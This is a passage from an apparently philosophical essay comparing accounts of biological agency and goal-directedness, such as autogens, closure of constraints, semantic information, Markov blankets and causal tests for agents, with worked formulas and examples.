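The processes are linked because the catalysts' reactions produce shell molecules as a by-product. Shells therefore grow best where the catalysts are most active, and are likely to enclose some of them. The enclosed catalysts can't drift apart, but they are cut off from the ingredients, so their reaction stops. If the shells close when s is still 6, for example, much of the supply is left. If heat or a knock later breaks a shell open, the catalysts are exposed to ingredients again and make more of each other and more shell molecules until a new shell closes. If there is enough material, two autogens may form in place of one.

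Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that a system can have a goal without being alive or having any experience. They say the autogen acts on its own behalf and that its target state has value for it. They also claim that two linked processes of this kind are necessary and sufficient for the simplest form of purpose. The relation between the processes persists even when new molecules take it over, so autogens could vary and evolve.

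The model shows how a lifeless system could repair itself by producing new material, which the marble in its bowl can't do. It is less clear whether the sealed autogen is a target or just another stopping point. Both processes stop when the shell closes, as the marble stops when it reaches the bottom of the bowl. The best reply is that the bowl comes from outside, whereas the autogen makes the shell that stops it. This difference is real, and it fits the requirement that conditions inside the system should determine the end state.

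The work requirement is harder to meet. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe the catalysts' reactions as driven by energy, but a catalyst supplies none, so the energy must already be in the ingredients. Both processes could then lose free energy throughout, in which case the autogen would perform no work cycle in Kauffman's original sense.

The claim about value needs a separate argument, as it did in Kauffman's case. If an autogen's shell breaks where there are no ingredients to rebuild it, its contents drift away. We can say that the autogen has failed or merely that it has ended, and the chemistry is the same either way. The autogen is also inactive for most of its existence. While its shell is intact, it lasts for the same reason a stone does, and it becomes active only when damaged.

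García-Valdecasas argues that a set of constraints that maintain one another may be a mere collection unless a higher-order constraint unites them and keeps the whole from falling apart. He thinks the autogen has such a constraint and closure of constraints does not. But the autogen's two chemical processes are united by their dependence on each other. If mutual dependence can unite them, it can presumably also unite the constraints in a cell.

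### The three accounts compared

All three accounts exclude the marble, the thermostat and the chess program, which don't make their own parts. As Mossio and Bich observe, a computer's components don't disintegrate when the machine is taken apart. The table shows how the accounts classify the remaining cases, as well as von Kiedrowski's hexamers and the autogen. The last column shows whether a system holds a target in Deacon's sense.

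| System | Autopoietic? | Closed constraints? | Holds a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | No | No |
| Hurricane | No | No | No |
| Stick and eddy | No | Apparently | No |
| Self-moving droplet | No | Probably not | No |
| Hexamers in a flask | No | Apparently | No |
| Autogen | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The oil droplet isn't autopoietic, because its surface would remain if its reaction stopped. The droplet's reaction and flow support each other for a while, but it makes neither its oil nor its fuel.

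Maturana and Varela meant autopoiesis to define life, so any system that met the definition would count as alive. The autogen is a difficult case for them because it produces its own boundary but stops production once the boundary is complete. Deacon and García-Valdecasas allow that one could describe it as a version of an autopoietic system, but they define it by its thermodynamics.

Closure of constraints, at least as Montévil and Mossio define it, admits the most systems. The autogen qualifies because its two catalysts already form a closed set, as the hexamers do. The shell may not belong to that set, though, because its pieces must still assemble after the catalysts' reactions produce them. Deacon's account is stricter about simple chemistry. It excludes the hexamers because they are only one terminal process, and nothing stops them before they reach equilibrium.

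All three improve on Kauffman's definition by counting the mule as an agent. None of them requires reproduction, so they also include the white blood cell that hunts bacteria but can no longer divide.

Closure may also extend to systems larger than an organism. Montévil and Mossio do not count a group of people in which some hunt and others cook as a single system, because the cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly. But Mossio and Bich have no objection in principle to counting an ecosystem as closed, and they accept that it would then have a purpose in the same sense as an organism. A pond whose plants, snails and bacteria maintain one another might qualify, though we would say that the snails, not the pond, are getting food.

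## Tests and measures of agency

To find out whether a system's constraints are closed, we have to know how it makes and repairs its parts. That is hard to work out for a bacterium and might be impossible for a sample from another planet. A test that didn't require this knowledge would help. We could interfere with the system and measure what happens to it, or compare descriptions of its behaviour to see which works best.

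### Scrambling what a system has to go on

A bird that hides seeds in autumn stores their locations in its brain. This record is correlated with the forest, and without it the bird might starve. Dust on the bird's feathers may also be correlated with the forest, but the bird doesn't need that correlation. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call any such correlation syntactic information. Semantic information is the part that a system needs to keep existing. This definition doesn't depend on evolutionary history, unlike Kauffman's "yum" and "yuck", so it would apply equally to a bacterium that chemists had assembled molecule by molecule.

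To measure how well a system keeps itself in existence, they use a viability function,

V = −S(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at some later time τ, and S is the entropy in bits. Viability is high when the system stays within a few states. The reason for this choice is that very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate that Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If a bacterium's atoms could be in almost any arrangement, it is almost certainly dead.

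The correlation between the system's initial state x and the environment's initial state y is their mutual information,

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

It is zero when the two are independent. To scramble the correlation completely, we replace p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). This amounts to taking many birds, each in its own forest, and reassigning them to the forests at random. The value of the information is the viability that the scrambling costs:

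ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual).

Here is a simple illustration. Food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a forager holds one bit of information about which. It has time to visit only one side. Suppose that being alive is a single state and that a dead forager is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 others. With its information, the forager always survives, and its entropy at the end is 0. After scrambling, it survives half the time. It is then alive with probability 1/2 and in each of the dead states with probability 1/2,048, so the entropy is

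½ × 1 + ½ × 11 = 6 bits.

One bit of information was therefore worth six bits of viability. Information can also bring in much more energy than it takes to acquire. Acquiring a bit at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that holds a million joules and lies in one of two places, so a system that has to guess misses out on half a million joules on average.

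A system may also have more information than it needs. In a simulation by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food lay in one of five places in a row, and the agent started in the middle with exact information about the food's location. That information amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent could eat food one place away without moving, so it didn't need to distinguish the three middle places from one another. Kolchinsky and Wolpert blurred the agent's information in different ways and found that the smallest amount that left its viability unchanged was 1.37 bits, which they count as its semantic information. Scrambling all the information reduced the agent's viability by about 22 bits.

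They apply the same reasoning to rocks and hurricanes. If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled to dust after a year as if we had left them alone. A rock therefore has high viability but gains almost nothing from information. This improves on Yamaki and Churiki's inequality, which a rock satisfied merely by lasting. A hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a supply of energy. But if we swapped the surroundings of hurricanes in the summertime Caribbean, keeping the sea warm and the air above it cool, they would be about as strong an hour later as if we had left them alone. A bird moved to a strange forest, however, can't find its seeds and is less likely to survive the year.

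The time scales weaken this comparison. A bird in a strange forest would also be alive after an hour. Following the storms for the several days that hurricanes last would be fairer. Storms would probably still score well below birds, since nothing in a storm records where the warm water is, but the one-hour case doesn't show this.

The formula also attributes semantic information to things that do nothing with it. Suppose a warehouse keeps blocks of salt in a hot, dry room and blocks of wax in a cold, wet one. Whether a block is salt or wax is perfectly correlated with its room, which gives one bit of mutual information. If we scramble the correlation, half the salt dissolves and half the wax melts, so the bit contributes to the blocks' survival. But the blocks aren't agents, because the person who stored them created the correlation.

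Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second measure that deals with this case, although they introduced it for another purpose. It concerns information that a system picks up as it goes along, and uses a quantity called transfer entropy,

I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ),

which measures how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state when we already know its present one. For the blocks it is zero, because knowing that a block is salt already tells us which room it is in. For a bacterium it is positive, because the sugar around the cell affects how soon it turns. We can scramble this flow at every step, so that the cell turns as often as before but without regard to the sugar, and see how much viability it loses.

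This second measure seems the better test of agency. It would also assign some agency to the chemical spots that grow toward food in the simulation by Froese, Virgo and Ikegami, since a spot whose growth didn't depend on where the food was would soon die. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could accept that, because they chose not to require separate sensors and motors.

These measures also allow for error. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would survive better if its information were scrambled, so that information has negative value. However, success always means the system's own continued existence. By this standard, a Pacific salmon makes a serious error when it uses a great deal of information to reach the stream where it will spawn and die.

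Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining agency by semantic information: the more a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. They leave open which measure to use. Any result depends on the system boundary, time scale and range of surroundings that the researcher chooses. For example, a bacterium in a dish where sugar is spread evenly scores zero, because there is nothing for it to find out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the boundary, time scale and surroundings that give the highest score. This would make the choice less subjective, but it requires a model of how the system would behave in surroundings where nobody has observed it. The researcher must also still choose the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that low entropy, for example, doesn't guarantee that a system is still the same thing, since a human being and a rhinoceros both have low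 entropy.

### Markov blankets

Friston's free-energy principle, which Yamaki and Churiki claimed was equivalent to their own, also connects existence with low entropy. The surprisal of a state is −ln p, where p is the state's probability, so an unlikely state has high surprisal. A system's entropy is the average surprisal of its states. A system that stays within a few likely states therefore keeps its surprisal low. Friston summed up the idea as "avoid surprises and you will last longer", a phrase Nave (2022) quotes when criticizing his theory in *Every body's gotta eat*.

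The principle also needs a boundary. Let μ stand for the states inside a system, η for the states outside, and b for those in between. The states in between form a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside, or about the inside from the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the receptors would be sensory and the flagella active.

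The inside and the outside can still be correlated, because both depend on the blanket. For each state of the blanket, there is an average state inside and a range of probable states outside. We can pair them up and treat the inside as if it encoded a belief, q(η), about what is outside. The free energy of that belief is

F = −ln p(b) + D,

where D measures how far q(η) is from the best estimate that the blanket allows, and is never negative. Free energy falls when the belief improves or when the blanket moves into a less surprising state. Friston's claim is that anything with a Markov blanket that lasts will look as if it infers the causes of what happens at its boundary and acts to keep surprises away.

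A system can behave as if one part were estimating the state of another, even though no part is finding anything out. An example is a row of three balls joined by springs. Another spring of the same strength ties each end ball to its own resting place, and heat makes all three balls jiggle. Once we know the middle ball's position, knowing where one end ball is doesn't help us predict where the other is, so the middle ball is a Markov blanket. When the middle ball is 2 millimetres to the right of its resting place, each end ball is on average 1 millimetre to the right of its own, so one end ball's average position is an accurate estimate of the other's.

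Nave objects that Friston's free energy principle reduces an organism's autonomy to a kind of stability that pendulums also have. A pendulum returns to its resting position after a push, and a candle flame recovers its usual shape and temperature after a light draught. Both can count as removing a surprise. In her view, Friston's followers must either treat talk of beliefs and goals as a convenient description or attribute purposes to nearly everything, which she calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

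Statisticians use Markov blankets to work out which variables in a model they can ignore when estimating another. In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made the related objection that it takes a further argument to show that a blanket in a model is a physical boundary between an agent and the world.

Friston's defenders can reply that the principle describes whatever lasts, with agents as a special case, and was never meant to pick out agents by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Friston thinks that agency arises in things that predict the results of their own behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens and try to reduce the difference. A pendulum doesn't predict what will happen if it swings left. This is a good reply, but it distinguishes agents from other things mainly by prediction and very little by whether they have a Markov blanket.

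Nave also gives a counterexample to prediction as a test of agency. The control centre of Britain's National Grid keeps its power lines at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and the weather, and by calling on reserves before a shortage occurs. The centre partly depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity and its backup generators would eventually stop in a long blackout. But its copper and silicon don't fall apart without power, and it can start again when the supply returns, whereas a cell's membrane and enzymes break down without the activity that they make possible. Nave concludes that we should look for closure of constraints, not control.

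The scrambling test gives a similar result for the pendulum. The pendulum has low entropy, like everything that stays in place, but exchanging the surroundings of many pendulums would not change how long they lasted. The control centre is a less clear case. If its forecasts were scrambled, it might well cause a blackout that shut it down, so it has some semantic information if we count "running" as its way of existing.

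### Agents relative to a description

Perhaps no measurement could settle whether a system is an agent, because calling it one is partly a decision about how to describe it. Dennett, whose view came up earlier as a way to ascribe beliefs to machines, takes this seriously and compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his argument, gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, we use what a thing is built to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, we ask what the system wants and believes, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given those desires and beliefs.

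A description in terms of goals can be useful even when a more detailed one exists. Bourrat and Barron (2026) note in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that goal-based explanations can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest how something might work. But usefulness comes in degrees and depends on who is predicting, and several researchers have tried to define it precisely.

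Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compare two kinds of description by Bayes' rule. A device description says directly which output follows from each input. An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will pursue it well. If B is the observed behaviour, then

P(agent | B) = P(B | agent) P(agent) / [P(B | agent) P(agent) + P(B | device) P(device)].

Suppose we watch a rat in ten different mazes. Each has one fork, with food on one side, and the rat takes the correct turn every time. A device description lists a turn for each maze. If we consider the 1,024 possible lists equally likely beforehand, the probability of this behaviour is 1/1,024. The description "it goes for the food, and errs one time in twenty" gives the same behaviour a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. If we start with even odds on the two descriptions, the probability that the rat is an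 agent is about 99.8%.

The goal of reaching the bottom of the bowl gives no such advantage in predicting the marble's movement, because gravity and friction predict it just as well. This is the result we want. But the rat's score depends on our having considered only lists. If we had included the device description "it turns toward the smell of food", it would have predicted the turns about as well as the goal did. The problem is worse for a bacterium. Under this definition, it might stop counting as an agent once biologists understood its behavior, because "it turns less often while the sugar increases" is a short and accurate device description.

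In their work on how to discover agents, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) avoid this by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Let T be the rule by which actions lead to outcomes and let π be the system's rule for choosing actions. The system is an agent if π depends on T, so that

π(T₁) ≠ π(T₂)

for at least some change from T₁ to T₂, with the system being allowed to take account of the change. They draw this as a causal diagram with two layers. One layer contains ordinary variables, such as an action and its outcome. The other contains a node for the mechanism that sets each variable, and an arrow from the outcome's mechanism to the action's mechanism is the sign of an agent.

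The diagram can also distinguish ends from means. An animal might learn to press a lever that opens a door to food. If we rewire the lever, the animal changes what it does, so its behaviour depends on how the lever affects the door. If the door no longer leads to food, the animal stops adjusting to changes in the lever, so opening the door is a means. But the animal still adjusts to changes in how its actions lead to food even if nothing further follows from the food, so food is the goal.

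A thermostat fails the test. If we connect it to a cooler instead of a heater, it still switches on when the room is cold and makes the room colder. An engineer who knew about the change would have wired it differently, so the engineer and the thermostat together pass. The mutant bacteria that still swim toward a substance they can no longer digest also fail, because they would keep doing so however little it helped them. Natural selection might change their behaviour over many generations, so the test has the awkward result that the agent seems to be the lineage rather than the cell.

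Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl begin from the other end, with the beliefs that someone might read into a machine. Suppose that a machine in state m receives an input s and moves to state f(m, s). An interpretation map, ψ, assigns to each state m a set of probabilities for some hidden fact h. The map is consistent if the machine's changes of state match the changes that a rational believer would make:

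ψ(f(m, s))(h) = P(s | h) ψ(m)(h) / Σₖ P(s | k) ψ(m)(k),

where the sum is over all the possible values k of the hidden fact, and the equation has to hold for every input that the current belief allows. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. To interpret the machine as an agent, we also attribute a goal to it, and its action in each state must be the best one for that goal, given the belief ψ(m).

For example, suppose a counter adds 1 whenever a coin lands heads and subtracts 1 whenever it lands tails. We can interpret the counter as judging whether the coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three, with a count of n representing odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the coin favours heads. Each head doubles these odds, as Bayes' rule requires, so this interpretation is consistent. But we could also interpret the same counter as judging whether the coin lands heads three times in four or one time in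 four, in which case a count of n represents odds of 3ⁿ to 1.

Even a stone has a consistent interpretation as a believer that never changes its mind because it regards everything that happens to it as irrelevant. Virgo and Biehl can accept this, since their maps specify precisely what someone commits to by calling a system a believer. The maps rule out some interpretations. For example, the interpretation in terms of odds would fail if the counter stuck at 10. But the maps don't determine which of the remaining interpretations is the system's own.

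Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem is general. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they divide into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts to pursue that goal. They claim that each condition depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make.

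Where an agent's boundary lies can depend on how we choose to draw it. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Identifying the source of action also involves a choice, since Kenton and colleagues said that finding an agent depends on which variables are in the model. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as adapting. A machine that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

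Abel and colleagues' most important argument is that behaviour doesn't determine a system's goal. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Even if we consider only serious candidates, a system that is indifferent to every outcome might do anything, so any behaviour is compatible with having no preferences. Researchers therefore add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals, which Abel and colleagues regard as part of the frame. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or its internal states.

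I think these arguments show less than that. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but whether two trains collide does not. Similarly, agency could depend on a frame while some comparisons come out the same in every frame useful for prediction. I struggle to think of a useful frame in which a marble adapts to its circumstances and a fox doesn't. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make the choice non-arbitrary. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

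Experiments also narrow the choice. Abel and colleagues say that behaviour observed without intervention does not determine a goal, but much of the evidence about goals comes from interventions. Examples include using artificial lamps with the plankton and changing how fast Egbert's simulated droplet could absorb its fuel. The standard itself remains relative, because experiments with lamps cannot show that the plankton ought to keep the light constant.

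### Does having an end make a difference?

For a realist, goals must be more than a useful way to describe behaviour. The participation criterion, which Froese and colleagues used to criticise Swenson's law, is meant as a test for any theory of goals. It requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed to an end from behaviour that isn't.

They illustrate the problem with a man called Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. A complex process in his brain also triggers the climbing. If that process is sufficient to move his legs, it is hard to see what his wanting adds. We could say that the wanting is the process, or the constraints that organise it. But then, they argue, the constraints alone produce the climbing, and the standard of success that distinguishes an end from any other constraint makes no difference. They therefore read the criterion strictly,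 so that a measurable difference doesn't count if physiology already explains it in its own terms.

They find that Swenson's law of maximum entropy production fails this test by construction. If every flow's goal is to produce entropy as fast as it can, "goal" is another name for what flows do anyway, and we can drop it without changing any prediction. Deacon's autogen, with its self-repairing shell, also fails. A complete description of the model contains only chemical reactions and the constraints on them, so calling the shell a target would not change the behaviour.

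Swenson could answer that if striving is the tendency to use up energy differences, it has the same effects as that tendency. Water, similarly, has effects even though it is just H₂O molecules. This answers the objection that the goal has no effects, but not the earlier objection that such a goal can't fail.

Deacon has a better answer, because his model allows a comparison. We could put the same catalysts and shell molecules in water but arrange that the catalysts' reactions don't produce the shell. After damage, the autogen would rebuild itself and the unlinked mixture would not. That is a measurable difference between a system with a target and one without, so the autogen meets the criterion as Froese and colleagues word it and fails only on their strict reading. Deacon would reject that reading, since he holds that a good model should contain no unexplained processes. He also doesn't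 claim that an absent end exerts a force. In his view, work needs both a constraint and a release of energy, and the end exists as a disposition of the material that can be preserved or lost.

No theory that completely explains goal-directed behaviour could pass on the strict reading. Froese and colleagues accept this and propose irruption theory, which leaves a gap in the explanation. They assume that an agent's motives affect its body, that we can't measure how they do so, and that the state of the body doesn't fully determine behaviour. Motives then appear in our measurements as noise, or "irruptions". They predict that during goal-directed behaviour, physiological processes become less predictable and produce entropy faster. The organism amplifies these small disturbances, and its internal and external constraints turn them into suitable action.

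The prediction is definite, but it would be difficult to test. Suppose that motives added a million random bits per second to a resting person's body. At the minimum of k ln 2 per bit, this would increase the body's entropy production by about three parts in 10¹⁷. We would instead have to look for amplified effects, for example in the brain, where fluctuations have many ordinary causes. Froese and colleagues describe end-directedness as a hypothesis of last resort, to be used only where no physiological cause has been found. New discoveries in physiology could therefore weaken the evidence for it.

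The theory also has a logical problem, because noise alone doesn't favour one end over another. A bacterium seeking sugar and one escaping from poison could be equally noisy, and they move in different directions because their receptors and motors are organised differently. That organisation is a constraint, and Froese and colleagues argued against their rivals that when constraints explain the behaviour, ends are superfluous. Their own theory may explain why goal-directed behaviour is less predictable, but it doesn't give the goal any more influence than Deacon does.

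### The charge that agency is untestable

Some biologists think the search for such a test is a mistake. In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne (2025) examine the claim that evolutionary biology should study the agency of organisms, and find no evidence that doing so could advance experimental research. They argue that complex feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection better explain what the claim's supporters want to explain. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the idea of organisms devising their own goals is "untestable and nonexplanatory", except for creatures that can report on their own mental states.

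DiFrisco and Gawne's central argument is that explaining behavior by goals can be circular. If we say that a cell swam to the sugar because that was its goal, and our only evidence of the goal is that the cell swam there, we have explained nothing. They want goals to be linked to some detectable feature of the system other than what it ends up doing, and doubt that anyone can do this without referring to natural selection. They regard an organism's goals as the outcomes that increase its evolutionary fitness, and goal-directedness as only a kind of adaptation.

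Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accepts that the point about circularity is a good one but thinks it can be answered. A fox that fails to catch a hare was still trying to catch it, and we could in principle find the brain circuits that governed the chase. He denies that natural selection competes with this explanation. Selection explains why foxes have such circuits, much as it explains why animals have eyes, but an account of vision still needs optics. Selection also doesn't predict whether a particular fox will chase a hare, since staying to look after its cubs can be adaptive too.

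This seems right about foxes. Ball then extends it to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and says the phage's encounter with a bacterium is as much a pursuit as the fox's. DiFrisco and Gawne had used the same example to make the opposite point. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers told stories about what the shapes were trying to do. DiFrisco and Gawne think we respond to the phage and the bacterium in a similar way.

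The evidence supports them here. A phage has no motor and generally meets a bacterium by drifting into it. Until they touch, knowing where the bacterium is doesn't help us predict the phage's next movement, so the transfer entropy is zero. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, a white blood cell that crawls after a bacterium is pursuing it, but the phage isn't pursuing anything. The example supports Ball in a way he didn't intend, because it shows that a claim of pursuit can be tested and found false.

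The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, also says that agency is testable. With Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, she defines it as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. Agency in this sense involves no conscious desire, and we can test for it by changing the conditions. But DiFrisco and Gawne could accept every result of such an experiment and still call it the discovery of a feedback mechanism.

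The remaining dispute is whether "agency" adds anything to that description. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires a scientific account of agency to explain where agency belongs among the causes of things and to show that some explanations cannot do without it. Supporters have met the first requirement better than the second. The shorter explanations that Bourrat and Barron describe are convenient, but we could do without them given enough time and computing power.

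The concept of agency might still be needed for comparisons. A fox, a white blood cell and a bacterium pursue food by entirely different mechanisms, and explaining each one separately wouldn't tell us what they have in common or why a phage doesn't share it. Henry Potter, who works on how to make agency a scientific concept, told Quanta Magazine that the best way forward is to develop empirical indicators for agency's different dimensions. Such indicators would have to predict something about a new organism that biologists didn't already expect from its known feedback mechanisms.

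## Is self-maintenance enough for having a goal?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of information treats continued existence as success, a standard that they chose without deriving it from anything. Several philosophers and biologists think we can justify it for any system that keeps itself going, because what happens to such a system matters to whether there will be a system at all. Their reasoning comes down to this:

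1. A self-maintaining system goes on existing only because of its own activity.
2. So some outcomes are good or bad for it.
3. Activity that answers to such a standard is goal-directed.

Therefore, self-maintaining systems have goals.

The first premise is almost a definition, but "only because of" could be misread, since a hurricane also depends on a warm sea and a bacterium on its food. The premise means that the system would end without its own activity, even if everything else it needs were still there. This is true of a flame, a hurricane and a bacterium, but not of a stone.

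### Why staying alive looks like an achievement

Hans Jonas gave the argument much of its appeal. A stone stays what it is by doing nothing, but an organism can't, because its material is always being replaced and only its organisation lasts. Barandiaran reports that Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free in that it isn't tied to any particular matter, and needful in that it must keep finding new matter. Freedom and need grow together. A plant takes in light where it stands, while a rabbit can look for food elsewhere but risks starving or being caught by a fox on the way. Jonas's followers therefore see continued existence as something an organism must achieve each day, which no law of nature guarantees.

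A theory of biological function provides a more technical defence. We say that mammals have hearts because hearts pump blood. This is puzzling as a causal explanation, because a heart has to exist before it can pump. One solution is that pumping blood helped the animal's ancestors survive and leave descendants with hearts. The organisational account, developed by Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others, is based instead on what the heart does in the living animal. Its pumping keeps the body alive, and the living body repairs the heart. Today's heartbeats therefore help explain why there will be a heart tomorrow, without any cause working backward in time.

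The same pattern applies to a whole organism. As García-Valdecasas describes Moreno and Mossio's view, "because it does Y" properly answers why a system S exists if Y maintains some of the conditions S needs. This also gives a standard by which a heart that stops pumping has failed, whatever anyone thinks of it, because it no longer does what keeps hearts in existence. Since the standard depends on what the heart does now, it would apply equally to an animal with no ancestors.

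García-Valdecasas objects that the organisational account confuses a purpose with a necessary condition. His example is that hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but nobody thinks heart attacks are what hearts are for. This is weak evidence against the account, which requires that an effect help keep the thing that produces it in existence, and heart attacks don't do that for hearts. To refute the account, he would need an example of something that persists because of one of its effects, even though that effect isn't good for anything.

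### The stick and its eddy

The stick pinned to a rock by its own eddy is such a case. The stick stays against the rock partly because it makes an eddy, and this explanation has the same form as that of the heart. Yet the eddy doesn't seem to be good for the stick, and nothing bad would happen to the stick if a flood carried it away.

Bedau, who denied that water is good for the vortex over a bath drain, says that X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own, if those interests don't depend on the value that anyone else places on Y, and if X promotes them or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense because it makes the plant better off, even though the plant has no attitude toward it. Bedau says that sticks, stones and solar systems have no interests. If so, the argument fails at the second premise, since a thing can depend on an outcome without having an interest in it.

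A defender could correctly reply that the eddy keeps the stick in place, not in existence. A stick that floats away is still a stick, so its existence never depended on its activity, and the first premise is false of it. But the arrangement of stick and eddy ends when the stick floats off, and we could treat that arrangement as the system. An oil droplet also outlasts its chemical reaction, so Egbert counted the combination of reaction, flow and movement as the thing that persists. Anyone who accepts his combination but rejects that of stick and eddy has to explain why only the first is a real individual.

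Another reply is that the stick and eddy produce nothing. The wood grew on a tree and the rock was already in the stream, whereas a cell makes most of the parts it relies on. This is a real difference, and a strong enough version of closure of constraints would capture it. But the same requirement excludes the hurricane and the flame, which makes neither its wax nor its wick. Someone who gives this reply can still conclude that organisms have goals, but has to give up the claim that self-maintenance is enough.

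Finally, one might accept that being pinned is good for the arrangement in a minimal sense. This is consistent, but "good for" then means only "helps to continue". In that sense, the second premise is true of every self-maintaining system, but the third is doubtful, because an activity can help a system to continue without being directed at anything. In Bedau's fuller sense, which involves interests, the third premise is plausible, but the second no longer follows from the first. The argument therefore looks sound only if "good" has the minimal sense in the second premise and Bedau's sense in the third.

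Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices don't, so defenders of the argument can say they are offering the start of such a theory. He discusses one difficulty for a theory of this kind. If we explain a thing's purposes by what is good for it, and what is good for it by its natural purposes, our explanation is circular. Bedau thinks it might still be informative, since we can explain many useful concepts only together with related ones. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone who hoped to derive goals from physical facts about a flame or a cell.

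García-Valdecasas makes the same point by asking who benefits. In a set of molecules that speed up one another's production, each round produces new molecules, and the old ones gain nothing from it. He argues that the set and the type of molecule can't benefit either, because they are abstractions. But a cell also replaces its molecules, and we don't conclude that nothing benefits from its metabolism. He needs to explain when a succession of molecules amounts to one individual, and he can't do that just by pointing out that the molecules are replaced.

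### Having an effect and acting for it

Suppose melted wax is good for a candle flame. The flame's heat melts the wax, so the heat has an effect that is good for the flame. It doesn't follow that the flame melts the wax in order to keep burning.

We can test whether a candle flame melts wax in order to keep burning by making the melting harmful. If a small tank of water hangs over the candle, with a wax plug sealing a hole in the bottom, the flame melts the plug as readily as it melts the wax around its wick, and the water puts the flame out. The flame heats wax in the same way whether this feeds it or puts it out, so nothing in its activity depends on whether the activity helps it.

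Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh to describe what is missing. If we hold a mechanism fixed and vary the starting conditions, the effects vary in a regular way, whereas if we hold a goal fixed, the *means* vary in a regular way so that the system still reaches the goal. A rabbit whose usual path is blocked takes another path to the clover, but the flame does the same thing in all conditions in which it burns.

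Mark Bickhard, who argued that flames do constrain themselves, makes this distinction by contrasting a candle flame with a bacterium. He calls the flame self-maintenant because it helps to keep itself burning, but it can't switch to another activity if the wax runs low. A bacterium swims on while that helps, and when the sugar around it decreases, it switches to tumbling and sets off in a new direction. Bickhard calls it recursively self-maintenant because it maintains its ability to maintain itself.

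This also allows for mistakes. On Bickhard's account, swimming straight on presupposes that there is food in that direction. When the chemical at the cell's receptors only resembles food, the presupposition is false, and the cell keeps swimming in a direction that would have helped if there had been food there. A flame makes no such presupposition. When the air runs short, it shrinks because it has less oxygen, and it has made no mistake.

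Switching alone isn't enough, since a thermostat switches too. The bacterium differs because its switching helps maintain the cell, including the receptors and motors that do the switching. A sceptic can still object that the motors respond to proteins inside the cell, which respond to sugar, and that nothing in the chain responds to survival itself. Defenders of the organisational account can fairly reply that the cell keeps breaking down and rebuilding the link between its receptors and motors, and that it can do this because the link brings in food. The link therefore exists today partly because of what it achieves. One could say something similar about the pinned stick, but the eddy has no alternative to switch to when conditions change.

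A better version of the third premise is therefore that activity is goal-directed if it changes with circumstances in ways that serve the system, and if the system maintains the parts responsible for those changes. The revised argument no longer covers all self-maintaining systems.

### Di Paolo on better and worse

Di Paolo found a related weakness in Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. A system is either autopoietic or it isn't. As García-Valdecasas explains the criticism, this provides only an all-or-nothing norm, which the system meets as long as it continues. A starving bacterium meets this norm as fully as a well-fed one until it stops producing itself. So the theory doesn't explain why a shortage of food is bad for the bacterium while it is still alive, or why one response is better than another.

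To see what is missing, let x be a cell's energy reserve, and suppose that the cell breaks down if x falls to 20 units. One cell has 50 units and is losing 5 a minute. Another has 30 and is gaining. If we ask only whether each is producing itself, they are equal. If we ask how far each is from breaking down, the first is better off. But the first cell is the one in trouble, because at its present rate it has

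(50 − 20)/5 = 6 minutes

left. What matters is the direction and speed of change as well as the present state.

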